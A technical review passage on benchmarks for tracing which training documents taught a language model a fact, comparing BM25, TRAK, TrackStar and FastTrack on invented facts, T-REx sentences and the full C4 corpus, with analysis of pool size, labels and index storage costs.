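Synthetic biographies show how much the variety of the text matters. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and drew each person's details independently at random, except for the city where they work, which follows from their employer. They could then give each person one biography or several with different wording, and shuffle the sentences.

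*Part 3.2* of the same series (2023) describes a model pretrained on everyone's biographies, fine-tuned on questions about some of the people and tested on questions about the rest. The model answered over 96.6% of the test questions correctly when pretraining included five reworded and shuffled biographies per person. Accuracy fell to 9.7% with a single biography per person, although the pretraining text still contained every answer. Mixing the questions into pretraining raised accuracy on single biographies to over 85%, and the paper compares this method to studying to pass the test.

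So a model can train on a fact and still be unable to produce it when a question words it differently. This affects tracing because the benchmark keeps only the facts a model answers correctly. If the documents vary little, the remaining facts are likely to be those whose query resembles the training text, which favours BM25.

*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) notes that even large models can fail to use new facts in reasoning after fine-tuning on limited text. As the title suggests, a likely reason is that they learn which names occur together rather than how they are related. If a model has learned only that two names occur together, the documents that taught it are the ones containing both names, and word matching finds exactly those.

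The amount of evidence a model needs also depends on what it has to learn. Besides the invented functions, Yu and colleagues taught their model invented rules for sorting objects. One rule sends a suitcase to the "Birch" queue if it has a red strap and to "Cedar" otherwise. The model reached 89% accuracy on new inputs after reading a single document per function 200 times, but only 55%, near chance, with a single document per rule. Three documents per rule raised accuracy to 69%, and fifty raised it to 96%.

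Models rarely train on a real document 200 times. That much repetition causes saturation, which puts methods that use the ordinary loss at a disadvantage, so not every artificial feature of these tests makes gradient methods look better.

### Links to what the model already knows

During fine-tuning, a model learns facts faster when they fit its existing knowledge. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted training questions by whether the model already knew the answer, then fine-tuned it on an equal mix of known and unknown facts. The model fitted the unknown facts substantially more slowly.

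Partial knowledge of a fact also helps a model learn it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports an experiment with the codes that the Human Phenotype Ontology, a medical catalogue, assigns to symptoms and other signs of disease. By the tenth pass through the data, the model had stopped learning any more of the codes it had partly encoded in pretraining, but it was still learning others at the twentieth.

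A model may learn an invented fact late, after it has fitted easier material, if the fact has no links to anything else. If training stopped soon afterwards, the fact's gradients would still be large, which would make raw gradient methods look better than they are. Training until the model answers perfectly removes this advantage.

Some invented facts do have links, and those cause a different problem. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) describes experiments that replaced the answers of a relation the model knew with arbitrary words. If "crab" stands for Europe, the model learns to answer "crab" for Italy. The experiments then tested the model on countries left out of fine-tuning. According to the title, the new answers carry over to these countries when the model represented the original relation linearly before fine-tuning, meaning that a linear classifier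 could read it from the hidden representations.

When a country is left out of training, no training document states the right answer about it, so the labels can only mark examples about other countries, as in the planted test in DATE-LM. Methods score well on such a test by finding examples of the same pattern, so their scores give little evidence about whether they can find the sentence that states a particular fact.

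Learning a new fact can also change a model's answers on unrelated topics. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a model that learned a text containing the word "vermilion" and then answered with it in unrelated contexts that called for a colour, replacing answers it had been confident in. The best predictor of this "priming" was the probability the model assigned to the keyword before learning the text, and the strong effects appeared below about 0.001. Invented answers are often improbable, so they should cause more priming than the answers to real facts.

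A document with the same invented answer may influence the prediction even when it is about something else. If it does, answer matching partly captures influence. But if each answer belongs to only one fact, a benchmark rewards answer matching because the answer alone identifies the documents that state the fact, whether or not they influenced the prediction. This is true of the invented functions of Yu and colleagues, each of which has its own answer token.

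Their analysis of which words carry the signal fits this concern. With the log-odds loss, the answer token made up 5 to 11 times its normal share of the ten highest-scoring positions in a document, and no other kind of token, including the function's name, exceeded 1.4 times. The distracting lines in the pool gave the same answers for other functions, but they hardly affected the dot product once it used only the ten highest-scoring tokens per document, so the method does more than match answers.

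The sorting rules remove the shortcut, because all 50 share the answers "Cedar" and "Birch". On these rules, the best gradient method reached a recall@N of only 0.55 with both of the paper's improvements, against 1.00 on the functions. The rules are harder in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from losing unique answers.

### Fine-tuning instead of pretraining

Most invented-fact benchmarks fine-tune a model that has already been trained, and this damages what the model already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on held-out questions peaked at 93% after the first one or two training passes, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. When the researchers trained it only on facts it already knew, accuracy stayed level. This control matters because earlier studies mostly mixed several kinds of knowledge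 in one training set, according to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025).

The same happens to models trained only on invented people. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning on new biographies quickly degraded the model's memory of the old ones, while the model learned the new facts slowly.

In the benchmark of Yu and colleagues, the damage is severe. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the original model got 49.5% right. It got 33.9% after learning the rules, 31.5% after the functions, and 19.7% after the functions with distracting lines. Guessing gives 11.1%. A tracing method tested on such a model is therefore tested on one that has lost some of its other knowledge.

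Batch size may explain some of this. When Hoyeon Chang and colleagues cut their batches from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure raised the probability more, but the fitted lines reached zero after only 2 to 3 billion tokens. Fine-tuning usually uses batches this small or smaller, so each update teaches the model more of the new text but also makes it forget more of the old.

Invented and real facts can also be learned by different weights. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, and they computed gradients only for the added weights. Those weights were trained only on the documents in the candidate pool, whereas the weights that hold a fact in a pretrained model are also used for billions of unrelated sentences. Tracing should therefore be easier in the LoRA setup for every gradient method, though nobody seems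 to have measured by how much.

### Unfamiliar names

Researchers invent names because it is hard to estimate how common a real fact is, even with access to the whole training corpus (*The Future of Facts*, 2026). The names can be very strange, as in that study's invented fact that "Hoibalbali" cures "Blue Striped Axzazari" disease.

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) measures the gap in familiarity between real and invented names. Its researchers sampled 1,000 names per relation, half of them invented, and counted how often each occurred in the Pile, the training corpus of the models they tested. Depending on the relation, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name between zero and two times. Some names meant to be new had therefore already appeared in the corpus, so benchmark builders with access to the training corpus should check whether it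 contains their invented names.

Rare names help BM25, which gives a name found in one of a million examples twice the weight of a name found in 1,000 of them. The rarer name also has fewer competing documents, because hardly any outside the benchmark contain it.

The lack of competing sentences also inflates the other methods' scores. Sentences that name only one of a fact's entities dominated the rankings that Sindlinger and colleagues examined. An invented entity has few such sentences unless the benchmark's builder writes them, so the pool lacks the sentences a method would be most likely to retrieve by mistake.

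Invented documents may have a recognisable style even when they use ordinary names. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of false facts implanted in models, raises this concern about probes, classifiers meant to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal state. A probe might instead detect that a fact came from synthetic text, so the researchers also implanted true facts through synthetic documents and included them in the probe's training.

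A tracing method could succeed in the same way by ranking all machine-written documents above all web pages, without telling one invented fact from another. This would inflate the scores of methods based on hidden representations or gradients, which respond to style, more than the score of BM25. Most of the benchmarks already guard against this by adding machine-written documents about other invented facts to the pool.

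### The same methods on invented and real facts

Yu and colleagues ran several methods on their invented facts and then on the real facts of FTRACE-TREx. For the invented facts they measured recall@N. For the real ones they used their removal test, recording how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on 50 facts when it trained without the 11,522 examples that a method ranked highest. Each cell with an arrow shows the method's published version, then the same method with the log-odds loss:

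| Method | Invented functions, recall@N | Invented rules, recall@N | Real facts, accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 8 → 40 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.48 | 30 → 44 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.22 | 7 → 22 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15 |

Some of the results on invented facts carry over to real ones. EK-FAC is the best gradient method in every column, and the log-odds loss, which the researchers developed on invented facts, also helps all three gradient methods on real facts. Their other improvement, scoring a document only by its ten highest-scoring tokens, carries over less well. With distracting lines in the pool, it raised EK-FAC's recall on the functions from 0.18 to 1.00, but on real facts it changed the accuracy drop by at most six points in either direction.

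BM25 and TRAK change places. BM25 is perfect on the invented facts and last on the real ones once the gradient methods use the log-odds loss. TRAK with that loss is almost useless on the invented rules but second on the real facts. Judged by the plain functions and rules alone, the new loss would have looked pointless for TRAK, although it multiplied the method's effect on real facts by nearly five. (With distracting lines, TRAK's recall on the functions did rise, from 0.00 to 0.24.)

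The two tests differ in more than the kind of fact. One scores methods on finding documents that state the fact and the other on finding documents that influence the answer, which alone could explain BM25's fall. The tests also use different models and texts of different lengths. Each invented document has about 240 tokens, while each FTRACE example is a single sentence. Shorter texts have less irrelevant material to average over, which may be why selecting the top tokens mattered so little on FTRACE.

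Researchers who use invented facts can reply that these tests needn't resemble real training to be useful. The tests rule out the usual explanations for a low score, such as missing labels, facts the model already knew, and guessable answers. A method that still can't find the source is unlikely to do better when thousands of web pages mention the same names. Published results support this argument, since adding the distracting lines lowered every gradient method's average score below 0.2.

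TRAK is a partial exception, because it had low recall on invented documents but a large effect on real facts. The reply is therefore strongest when both tests measure the same thing. A poor result on invented facts is a good reason to look for the cause, and one such search led to the log-odds loss. On this evidence, though, a poor result isn't enough to discard a method. A good result is even weaker evidence, since unique names, unique answers and freshly trained weights can all produce one.

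A fairer comparison would match real and invented facts in everything else. *From Style to Facts* (2025), a study of what nearly 700 models learned from fine-tuning, pairs each real person, animal or company with a fictional counterpart and gives both the same number of facts. Tracing researchers could borrow this design, but they would have to take the real facts from events after the model's training data ends, so that the model doesn't already know them. They could then test every method on the same number of documents, in the same style, about real and invented subjects. Any remaining difference in the rankings would come from the facts themselves.

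## Choosing the set of documents a method must search

A tracing score means little unless the reader knows the size and make-up of the candidate pool. A method that ranks the right sentence above 99.9% of all others would usually put it first in a pool of 300 sentences, but would rank about 19,600 wrong sentences above it in a pool of 19.6 million.

### Why FTRACE searches a few hundred examples

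Akyürek and colleagues spent about 15 minutes of GPU time per query to score a few hundred examples with TracIn. At that speed, scoring all 1.56 million training examples would take about six weeks per query, or 70 years for the 600 queries in the main test. Storing the gradients for reuse wasn't practical either. A gradient over all 580 million weights of mT5 takes up 2.3 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so the gradients for the whole training set would take up 3.6 million gigabytes for each saved copy of the model.

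Random projection would have cut both costs. It multiplies a gradient by a fixed random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, which roughly preserves dot products. Akyürek and colleagues decided against it because a poor result could then have come from the compression instead of the method. They gave each query a small pool instead, made up of four groups:

- every labelled proponent of the query
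- the 100 examples that BM25 ranks highest in the whole training set
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
- 100 random examples of any kind

The first group of documents in the candidate set contains all the proponents (the examples a method should retrieve), so every method has the chance to find them all. The second contains distractors (wrong examples) that share many words with the query. The third contains distractors for gradient methods, which tend to retrieve examples with the same answer as the query. There are usually fewer than 300 distractors, because BM25's top 100 also includes many proponents.

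### What an upper bound can establish

Scores on such a pool are upper bounds on scores on the full training set. Reciprocal rank depends only on how many wrong examples rank above the first labelled proponent. The pool contains all the proponents but only some of the wrong examples, so that count can't be higher in the pool than in the full set.

BM25 is the exception, because the pool contains everything it ranks near the top. Its score is therefore practically the same on the pool and on the full set. For any other method $M$ that scores below BM25 on the pool, it follows that

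$$\text{MRR}_{\text{full}}(M)\le\text{MRR}_{\text{pool}}(M)<\text{MRR}_{\text{pool}}(\text{BM25})\approx\text{MRR}_{\text{full}}(\text{BM25})$$

This is a strong result for very little computation. On the real facts, the best combination of TracIn and hidden representations had an MRR of 67.7, compared with 77.6 for BM25, so the combination would also do worse than BM25 in a full search.

A method that beats BM25 on the pool may not beat it on the full 3.19 million examples. TracIn had a perfect MRR on the invented facts, against 87.7 for BM25, but its score on the full set could be anything. The pool also can't show which of two methods other than BM25 is better, because both scores are upper bounds and one may be much further above the true score than the other. With the fine-tuned model, hidden representations scored 64.3 on the real facts and TracIn scored 48.6, but a full search could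 reverse that order.

The pool also favours methods that use the model, because it includes the wrong examples that BM25 ranks highest but not those that TracIn ranks highest. The 100 wrong examples that contain the right answer are a random sample of that kind. Other kinds, such as long texts with large gradients, appear only by chance among the 100 random examples. Even if none of those 100 outranks the proponent, up to 3% of the training set (about 47,000 examples) could still do so, at 95% confidence.

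A fairer pool would include the wrong examples that each compared method ranks highest. Finding them exactly requires a full search, but a search with compressed gradients could produce a few hundred candidates per query for the exact method to rerank. The resulting score would still be an upper bound, but a much tighter one.

### How scores fall as the pool grows

A simple model shows how much the size matters. Suppose a query has one labelled proponent and $N$ distractors, and each distractor independently outranks the proponent with probability $p$. If $K$ distractors do so, the proponent's rank is $K+1$, and the expected reciprocal rank is

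$$\sum_{k=0}^{N}\frac{1}{k+1}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}=\frac{1-(1-p)^{N+1}}{(N+1)\,p}$$

The right-hand side follows from the identity $\frac{1}{k+1}\binom{N}{k}=\frac{1}{N+1}\binom{N+1}{k+1}$, which turns the sum into the probabilities of a binomial distribution with $N+1$ trials, without the term for zero successes. When $Np$ is large, the result is close to $1/(Np)$, so a pool ten times as large gives a score about a tenth as high.

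The columns below are a pool about the size of FTRACE's, a pool of 10,000, a pool of half a million (roughly the number of sentences in the FTRACE training set), and the 19.6 million sentences of T-REx:

| Chance that a distractor outranks the proponent | 300 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 19.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
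| 1 in 1 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The last three methods are practically tied at the top with 300 distractors, but with 19.6 million, the best of the three scores over 800 times as high as the worst.

In this model, $p$ is the same for every query, so a larger pool never changes the order of two methods. Real methods do well on some queries and badly on others, so a larger pool can change their order. Suppose method A has $p=0.001$ on every query, while method B ranks the proponent first on half the queries and has $p=0.05$ on the rest. With 300 distractors, A scores 0.86 and B scores 0.53. With 19.6 million, A scores 0.00005 and B scores 0.50.

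Missing labels also lower scores more in a large pool, so they account for some of the drop in a full search. An unlabelled sentence that states the fact will outrank the labelled one about half the time, even if the method is perfect. A random sample of 300 distractors would almost never include such a sentence, but a full search includes them all. If three unlabelled sentences are as good as the labelled one, a perfect method has an expected reciprocal rank of 0.52 in the full search and nearly 1 on the small pool.

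### TRAK on 300 distractors and on 19.6 million sentences

TRAK, a gradient method proposed in 2023 as a better alternative to TracIn, compresses gradients by random projection and corrects for directions that many gradients share. It also replaces the loss with the log-odds of the correct token. In *TRAK*'s test, each query's pool held all the labelled proponents and 300 distractors from FTRACE-TREx. TRAK had an MRR of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25.

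TracIn's score of 0.09 is far below the 0.49 to 0.62 that Akyürek and colleagues measured. *TRAK* notes that the figures are not comparable because it used a smaller model (mT5-small). Tuning may also contribute to the gap, since TracIn's scores in the original study depended heavily on the layer and on normalisation.

Chang and colleagues replicated the small test and got an MRR of 0.401 for TRAK, close to the published figure. On the full 19.6 million T-REx sentences, TRAK's MRR and hit rate@10 were both 0.001, so it found a labelled sentence in its top ten results for only about five of the 5,415 queries.

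Given the formula, a drop this large is unsurprising. With one proponent and 300 distractors, an MRR of 0.401 corresponds to $p\approx0.007$, and the same $p$ would give an MRR of 0.000007 in a pool of 19.6 million. But pool size can't be the whole explanation, because other gradient methods have an MRR of 0.27 or more on the same 19.6 million sentences.

Chang and colleagues trace most of the failure to the lack of normalisation and to the way TRAK converts log-odds back into loss. For a token with probability $p_t$ and log-odds $f_t=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$, the gradient of the loss is $-(1-p_t)\nabla f_t$. A text has many tokens, and each needs its own factor. TRAK uses a single factor for the whole text, based on the average probability $\bar p$:

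$$\nabla L=-\sum_t(1-p_t)\,\nabla f_t\qquad\text{but TRAK uses}\qquad-(1-\bar p)\sum_t\nabla f_t$$

A text of two tokens might contain the predictable end of a familiar phrase ($p=0.99$) and the answer to the query ($p=0.1$). The correct factors are 0.01 and 0.9, but TRAK gives both tokens 0.455, so the predictable one gets 90 times too much weight relative to the answer. In one version of the method, replacing the per-token factor with a per-text factor lowered the MRR from 0.122 to 0.001. TRAK's factor also has very little effect, because it ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0 across the candidate sentences.

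(With a factor per token, the log-odds version is mathematically the same as the ordinary loss. In a direct comparison the two had MRRs of 0.293 and 0.295, so differences of 0.002 in this study probably mean nothing.)

Yu and colleagues found that uncorrected log-odds improved gradient methods on FTRACE, which seems to contradict this. The results probably differ because Yu and colleagues score only the missing answer, whereas Chang and colleagues sum over every token of a sentence. Most of those tokens are function words, punctuation and the ends of words, and log-odds magnify the gradients of exactly these.

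The fall from 0.401 to 0.001 is therefore a poor measure of the effect of pool size alone. The form of the text may also have changed, and Chang and colleagues don't say which model or queries they used for the small test. But the fall does show that a respectable score on 300 distractors is no evidence that a method works on millions.

### How TrackStar scores a sentence

TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues developed for large pools, combines several corrections from earlier work. Its score is the cosine between two processed gradients:

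$$\text{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert},\qquad G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt V}$$

1. **Gradient.** The method takes the loss gradient for all weights except the embedding table. (In FTRACE, the embedding table alone had worked best.) For a query, only the answer counts towards the loss.
2. **Rescaling.** It divides each weight's gradient by $\sqrt V$, where $V$ is the optimiser's running estimate of that weight's squared gradient. Otherwise a few weights with habitually large gradients would dominate.
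3. **Projection.** The random projection $P$ shortens the result to 65,536 numbers. To keep $P$ small, the method multiplies each gradient matrix by one random matrix on the left and another on the right. For a matrix of 4,096 by 16,384 weights and an output of 4,096 numbers, an ordinary projection matrix would have 275 billion entries. The two smaller matrices have 1.3 million.
4. **Shared directions.** The matrix $R$ records which directions are common among gradients, and multiplying by $R^{-1/2}$ shrinks those directions.
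5. **Normalisation.** Dividing by the lengths removes the advantage of texts with large gradients.

The processed gradients of 19.6 million sentences take up about five terabytes at four bytes per number. The method computes them once and reuses them for every query.

The fourth step is the main new idea. All queries about the same relation share a template, such as "is located in the following country:", so a large part of each query's gradient comes from the template. Suppose the first component of a gradient reflects the template and the second reflects the particular fact. The query's gradient is $(10,1)$, a sentence that only resembles the template has $(8,0)$, and a sentence stating the fact has $(3,2)$. Their cosines with the query's gradient are 0.995 and 0.883, so the sentence that only resembles the template ranks higher. Shrinking the first component of all three gradients by a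 factor of ten changes the cosines to 0.707 and 0.804, which puts the sentence stating the fact first.

Most methods estimate $R$ from the training examples, where the templates of a particular test hardly appear. Chang and colleagues mix in a second estimate from the test queries:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{queries}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{training}}$$

The T-REx experiments use $\lambda=0.9$, which shrinks roughly the 1,000 strongest of the 65,536 directions in the queries. Using the queries alone would overcorrect by inflating every direction that is rare among them.

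### What each correction is worth

Adding the corrections one at a time shows how much each contributes on the 19.6 million sentences. All the versions below use the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Method | MRR | Hit rate@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient dot product | 0.064 | 0.114 |
| Normalised | 0.266 | 0.358 |
| Normalised, $R$ from training examples | 0.290 | 0.399 |
| Normalised, rescaled by $\sqrt V$ | 0.300 | 0.413 |
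| Normalised, with both | 0.295 | 0.406 |
| TrackStar (both, with the mixed $R$) | 0.365 | 0.496 |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 |

Normalisation makes by far the largest difference. Rescaling and the ordinary $R$ each add about 0.03 but do no better together, probably because both correct for the typical size of gradients, one weight by weight and the other direction by direction. The mixed $R$ adds another 0.07. Even so, Chang and colleagues found that BM25 and Gecko, neither of which uses the model, were far ahead. (The order reverses when the test is how much a sentence changes the model's prediction.)

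TrackStar's success also varies a lot between queries. Only half of them have a hit in the top ten, but when TrackStar does find a labelled sentence, it usually ranks it first or second. If every distractor had the same small chance of outranking the proponent, an MRR of 0.365 would mean that about 2.5 sentences ranked above it on average, and nearly every query would have a hit in the top ten.

Some choices may inflate the method's scores. The mixed $R$ depends on the test queries, though not on their labels, and Chang and colleagues also tested a few values of $\lambda$. The wording of the queries also affects the results. With two other sets of templates, TrackStar's MRR fell to 0.331 and 0.299, while BM25's rose slightly. The drop to 0.299 is nearly as large as the gain from the mixed $R$.

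The number of dimensions may limit TrackStar, since its scores for the 8-billion-parameter model were still rising at 65,536, the most that memory allowed. Scores also rose with the size of the model and the amount of text it had trained on, so TrackStar might retrieve more labelled sentences with a stronger model.

The pool comes from Wikipedia introductions, while the models were trained on C4. C4 may contain some of the same text, but a sentence can be a labelled proponent even if the model never saw it. For an unseen sentence, a gradient score estimates the effect that training on it would have.

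### FastTrack's pool of 10,000 and its language-model judge

*FASTTRACK* uses a pool of intermediate size. It searches the same 10,000 examples for each of 100 random queries from FTRACE-TREx. The pool contains every labelled proponent of those queries, and the rest of it is random examples.

The method, FastTrack, doesn't use the traced model at all. It works in two stages:

1. Before any query arrives, it converts all the training examples to vectors and groups similar ones into clusters, splitting each cluster until none has more than 100 examples. GPT-4 then writes five to ten keywords for each cluster.
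2. For each query, a fuzzy text match picks clusters with similar keywords. GPT-4 reads the examples in those clusters in batches of 15 and marks each one as supporting the query or not.

FastTrack returns a set instead of a ranking, so the comparison uses F1. Each ranking method gets the cut-off that gives it the best average F1:

| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden representations | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
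| TracIn | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| BM25 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| FastTrack | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| FastTrack with a perfect judge | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The last row is an upper bound set by the first stage, because the judge receives only examples from clusters that the text match found. Combining three different clusterings raised the upper bound on recall from 0.65 to 0.83.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to BM25, because a ranking method must return the same number of examples for every query. If one query has two proponents and another has 50, even a perfect ranking has an average F1 of at most 0.54, whichever cut-off it uses, whereas a method that chooses how many examples to return can reach 1. BM25's figures suggest that returning a fixed number of examples lowered its score. Its average precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.50, but the reported average F1 is 0.40, which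 means that precision and recall were often high on different queries.

TracIn's low score is due partly to a pool much larger than FTRACE's and partly to a change in scoring. In the original benchmark, one high-scoring masked version was enough for the whole sentence, but now every masked version seems to count as a separate correct answer. TracIn struggles to find versions that mask a different word than the query does.

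For BM25, the larger pool may be easier. A random sample of 10,000 examples is only 0.6% of the training set, so on average it would include fewer than one of the 100 wrong examples that BM25 ranks highest. FTRACE's much smaller pool is built to include them. On VitaminC, a dataset of claims and Wikipedia revisions, adding 90,000 irrelevant examples to a pool of 10,000 lowered BM25's F1 only from 0.55 to 0.53 and FastTrack's from 0.91 to 0.88. Rewording the queries with a paraphrasing program hurt BM25 much more, lowering the precision of its first result on FTRACE-TREx from 0.83 to 0.62.

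Some of FastTrack's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. For the query that "President of the Executive Yuan" is a legal term in Taiwan, GPT-4 rejected two of the labelled proponents. The first refers to a politician as the Premier of Taiwan, another name for the same office, so the researchers blame GPT-4 for missing the connection. The second is about a governor of Taiwan Province who became vice president and doesn't mention the office, so they think it was probably mislabelled.

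The query is also strange. The fact is presumably that the office belongs to Taiwan's government, but LAMA's template turns this into a claim about legal terms that hardly any sentence would make. The GPT-4 prompt handles this with a worked example about members of the Scottish Parliament, which instructs the judge to accept a sentence that merely uses the title in its political setting. This guidance probably helps FastTrack agree with the labels, and BM25 doesn't receive it.

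Some VitaminC claims had supporting passages without a label, so the researchers checked the right answers for 100 queries by hand and tested only on those. GPT-4, the judge, made mistakes on VitaminC too. One claim was that Kerala had more than 20 confirmed COVID-19 cases as of 14 March. GPT-4 accepted passages reporting 182 cases on 28 March and 202 a day later, on the grounds that there must have been more than 20 two weeks earlier, which doesn't follow.

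## Tracing facts through the whole pretraining corpus

The 19.6 million T-REx sentences are only a selection of text, and the traced model may not have been trained on all of them. Finding where a model learned a fact requires searching everything it was trained on. Chang and colleagues did this for an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained for two epochs on the English part of C4. They searched all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) for the same 5,415 facts as in their T-REx test.

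### Long, mixed text without labels

A candidate in the T-REx test is one sentence. A C4 passage has 438 tokens on average and can have 2,048, so the words that state a fact are usually a small part of it. This is a problem for gradient methods, because the gradient of a passage is the sum of its tokens' gradients. Suppose a passage has $n$ sentences with gradients of equal length that point in unrelated directions, and only one sentence states the fact. If that sentence alone has a cosine of $c$ with the query, the whole passage has

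$$\cos(\text{passage},q)=\frac{c}{\sqrt n}$$

With $c=0.5$ and 20 sentences, the cosine falls to 0.11, and a short text that only mentions the right name could easily score higher. Without normalisation, long passages have the advantage instead, because their gradients are larger. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, a document that had taught the model the answer ranked 582nd out of 1,000 with the usual loss and first with the log-odds loss.

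BM25 also penalises length, but repetition can make up for it. With $k_1=1.5$ and $b=0.75$, a name that occurs once in the longest C4 passages counts 0.38, compared with 1 in a passage of average length. If it occurs five times, it counts 1.18. A long article about Carleton College will repeat the name, so the article still ranks well.

C4 also contains kinds of text that a pool of Wikipedia sentences doesn't. For the citizenship of Ryan Miller, TrackStar's top passage starts with a hockey goalkeeper and drifts into football jerseys and martial arts, like spam stitched together from other pages. For the origin of the name "Disneyland", the top passage explains that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which matches the relation but not the entities. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one of the top results was a page that repeats "Sorry, this entry is only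 available in English and All Languages" many times. Chang and colleagues suspect that such repetition adds up to a high score. Other results state the fact directly. In an example from Chang and colleagues' conference slides, the passage retrieved for the birthplace of Jacques-Louis David calls him a French painter born in Paris.

Nobody has aligned C4 with a knowledge base, so the entailment model provides the labels, and only for the passages that each method retrieves. These labels are enough to compute the hit rate, the MRR and the share of the top ten passages that support the fact, but not recall.

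The MRR is also slightly too low if the judge read only ten results per query, as seems likely. A first supporting passage at rank 11 or below then counts as zero instead of up to 1/11. This lowers the MRR of TrackStar, which misses on 48.5% of the queries, by at most 0.044 and that of BM25 by at most 0.014, which is far too little to change their order.

### The C4 results

The table sets the results on C4 beside those on T-REx. The two gradient baselines use the same rescaling by $\sqrt V$ as TrackStar but leave out $R$, the correction for shared directions:

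| Method | MRR, T-REx | MRR, C4 | Hit rate@10, T-REx | Hit rate@10, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.687 | 0.773 | 0.845 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.636 | 0.794 | 0.826 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.338 | 0.496 | 0.515 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.300 | 0.252 | 0.413 | 0.393 |
| Gradient dot product | not tested | 0.003 | not tested | 0.015 |

(Versions of the paper differ on this test, and one omits the dot product's MRR and hit rate.)

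TrackStar ranked a supporting passage in its top ten, out of 365 million, for just over half of the facts. This is good for a gradient method, since TRAK found almost nothing among 19.6 million sentences, but BM25 and Gecko still did much better. As on T-REx, TrackStar did better than both on influence. One training step on a passage it retrieved raised the probability of the answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for BM25 and 0.54 for Gecko.

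It is tempting to conclude that BM25 works better on web text than on Wikipedia, since its MRR is 0.095 higher. But the labelling rule changed along with the corpus, so the two figures aren't comparable. At least four things differ between the tests:

- On T-REx, a sentence counts only if the alignment or the string match had labelled it. On C4, any passage that the judge accepts counts, so a method no longer loses points for correct text that nobody labelled.
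- The judge also accepts some passages that don't support the fact, and long passages give it more chances to do so.
- A fact has 2.5 labelled sentences on average in T-REx. More than half of the queries have over 100 C4 passages that mention both entities, and even if only some of those state the fact, there are many more right answers to find.
- The pool has 19 times as many candidates.

The first three differences raise scores and the fourth lowers them. The net effect depends on the method, since TrackStar's MRR fell by 0.027 while BM25's rose. Longer texts have larger gradients, so the researchers increased the weight of the queries in TrackStar's $R$ from 0.9 to 0.99 to keep shrinking about the same 1,000 directions.

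Running the entailment judge on each method's top ten T-REx sentences would take little compute and could separate the effect of the labelling rule from that of the corpus. It would give a second score for the same retrievals, so the gap between the two scores would come from the labels alone. Any remaining difference from the C4 results would come from the text.

### Storage and computation

For a model with 8 billion parameters, a full gradient takes up 16 gigabytes per training example at two bytes per number, as *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) points out. The gradients of all C4 passages would fill 5.8 million terabytes. TrackStar's projection shortens each one to 65,536 numbers, and at four bytes per number the index takes up

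$$365{,}000{,}000\times 65{,}536\times 4\ \text{bytes}\approx 9.57\times10^{13}\ \text{bytes}$$

This is 96 terabytes, or 87 tebibytes (a tebibyte is $2^{40}$ bytes). Chang and colleagues give the size as "87TB", so they were presumably using tebibytes.

Building the index requires a forward and a backward pass over every passage. The model trained on C4 twice, so this takes roughly half as much computation as training it did. After that, most of the time in a search is spent reading the index. A system that reads five gigabytes per second would need more than five hours to read it once, though a single reading can serve all the queries.

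In *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), a search with an earlier projection method, using 1,000 queries and 233,000 training examples, took 211 seconds, 96% of which went into loading gradients. *LoRIF* instead stores each projected gradient matrix as the product of two short vectors. This cut the search to 11 seconds, and a further approximation cut it to 7. Applied to TrackStar, the same method would store each 64-by-64 block as 128 numbers instead of 4,096, shrinking the C4 index from 96 terabytes to 3. The product only approximates the original matrix, but using some of the saved space for a longer projection more than made up for the loss. The largest test had 3.8 million examples, about 1% of the number in C4.

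Another option is to use only part of the model. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses only the output layer, whose gradient for each token is the product of a prediction error and a hidden representation. Both come from a forward pass, so the method doesn't need backpropagation. On a 1-billion-parameter model, its index was 28 to 112 times smaller than that of an earlier method. The paper also applies the method to models with up to 32 billion parameters.

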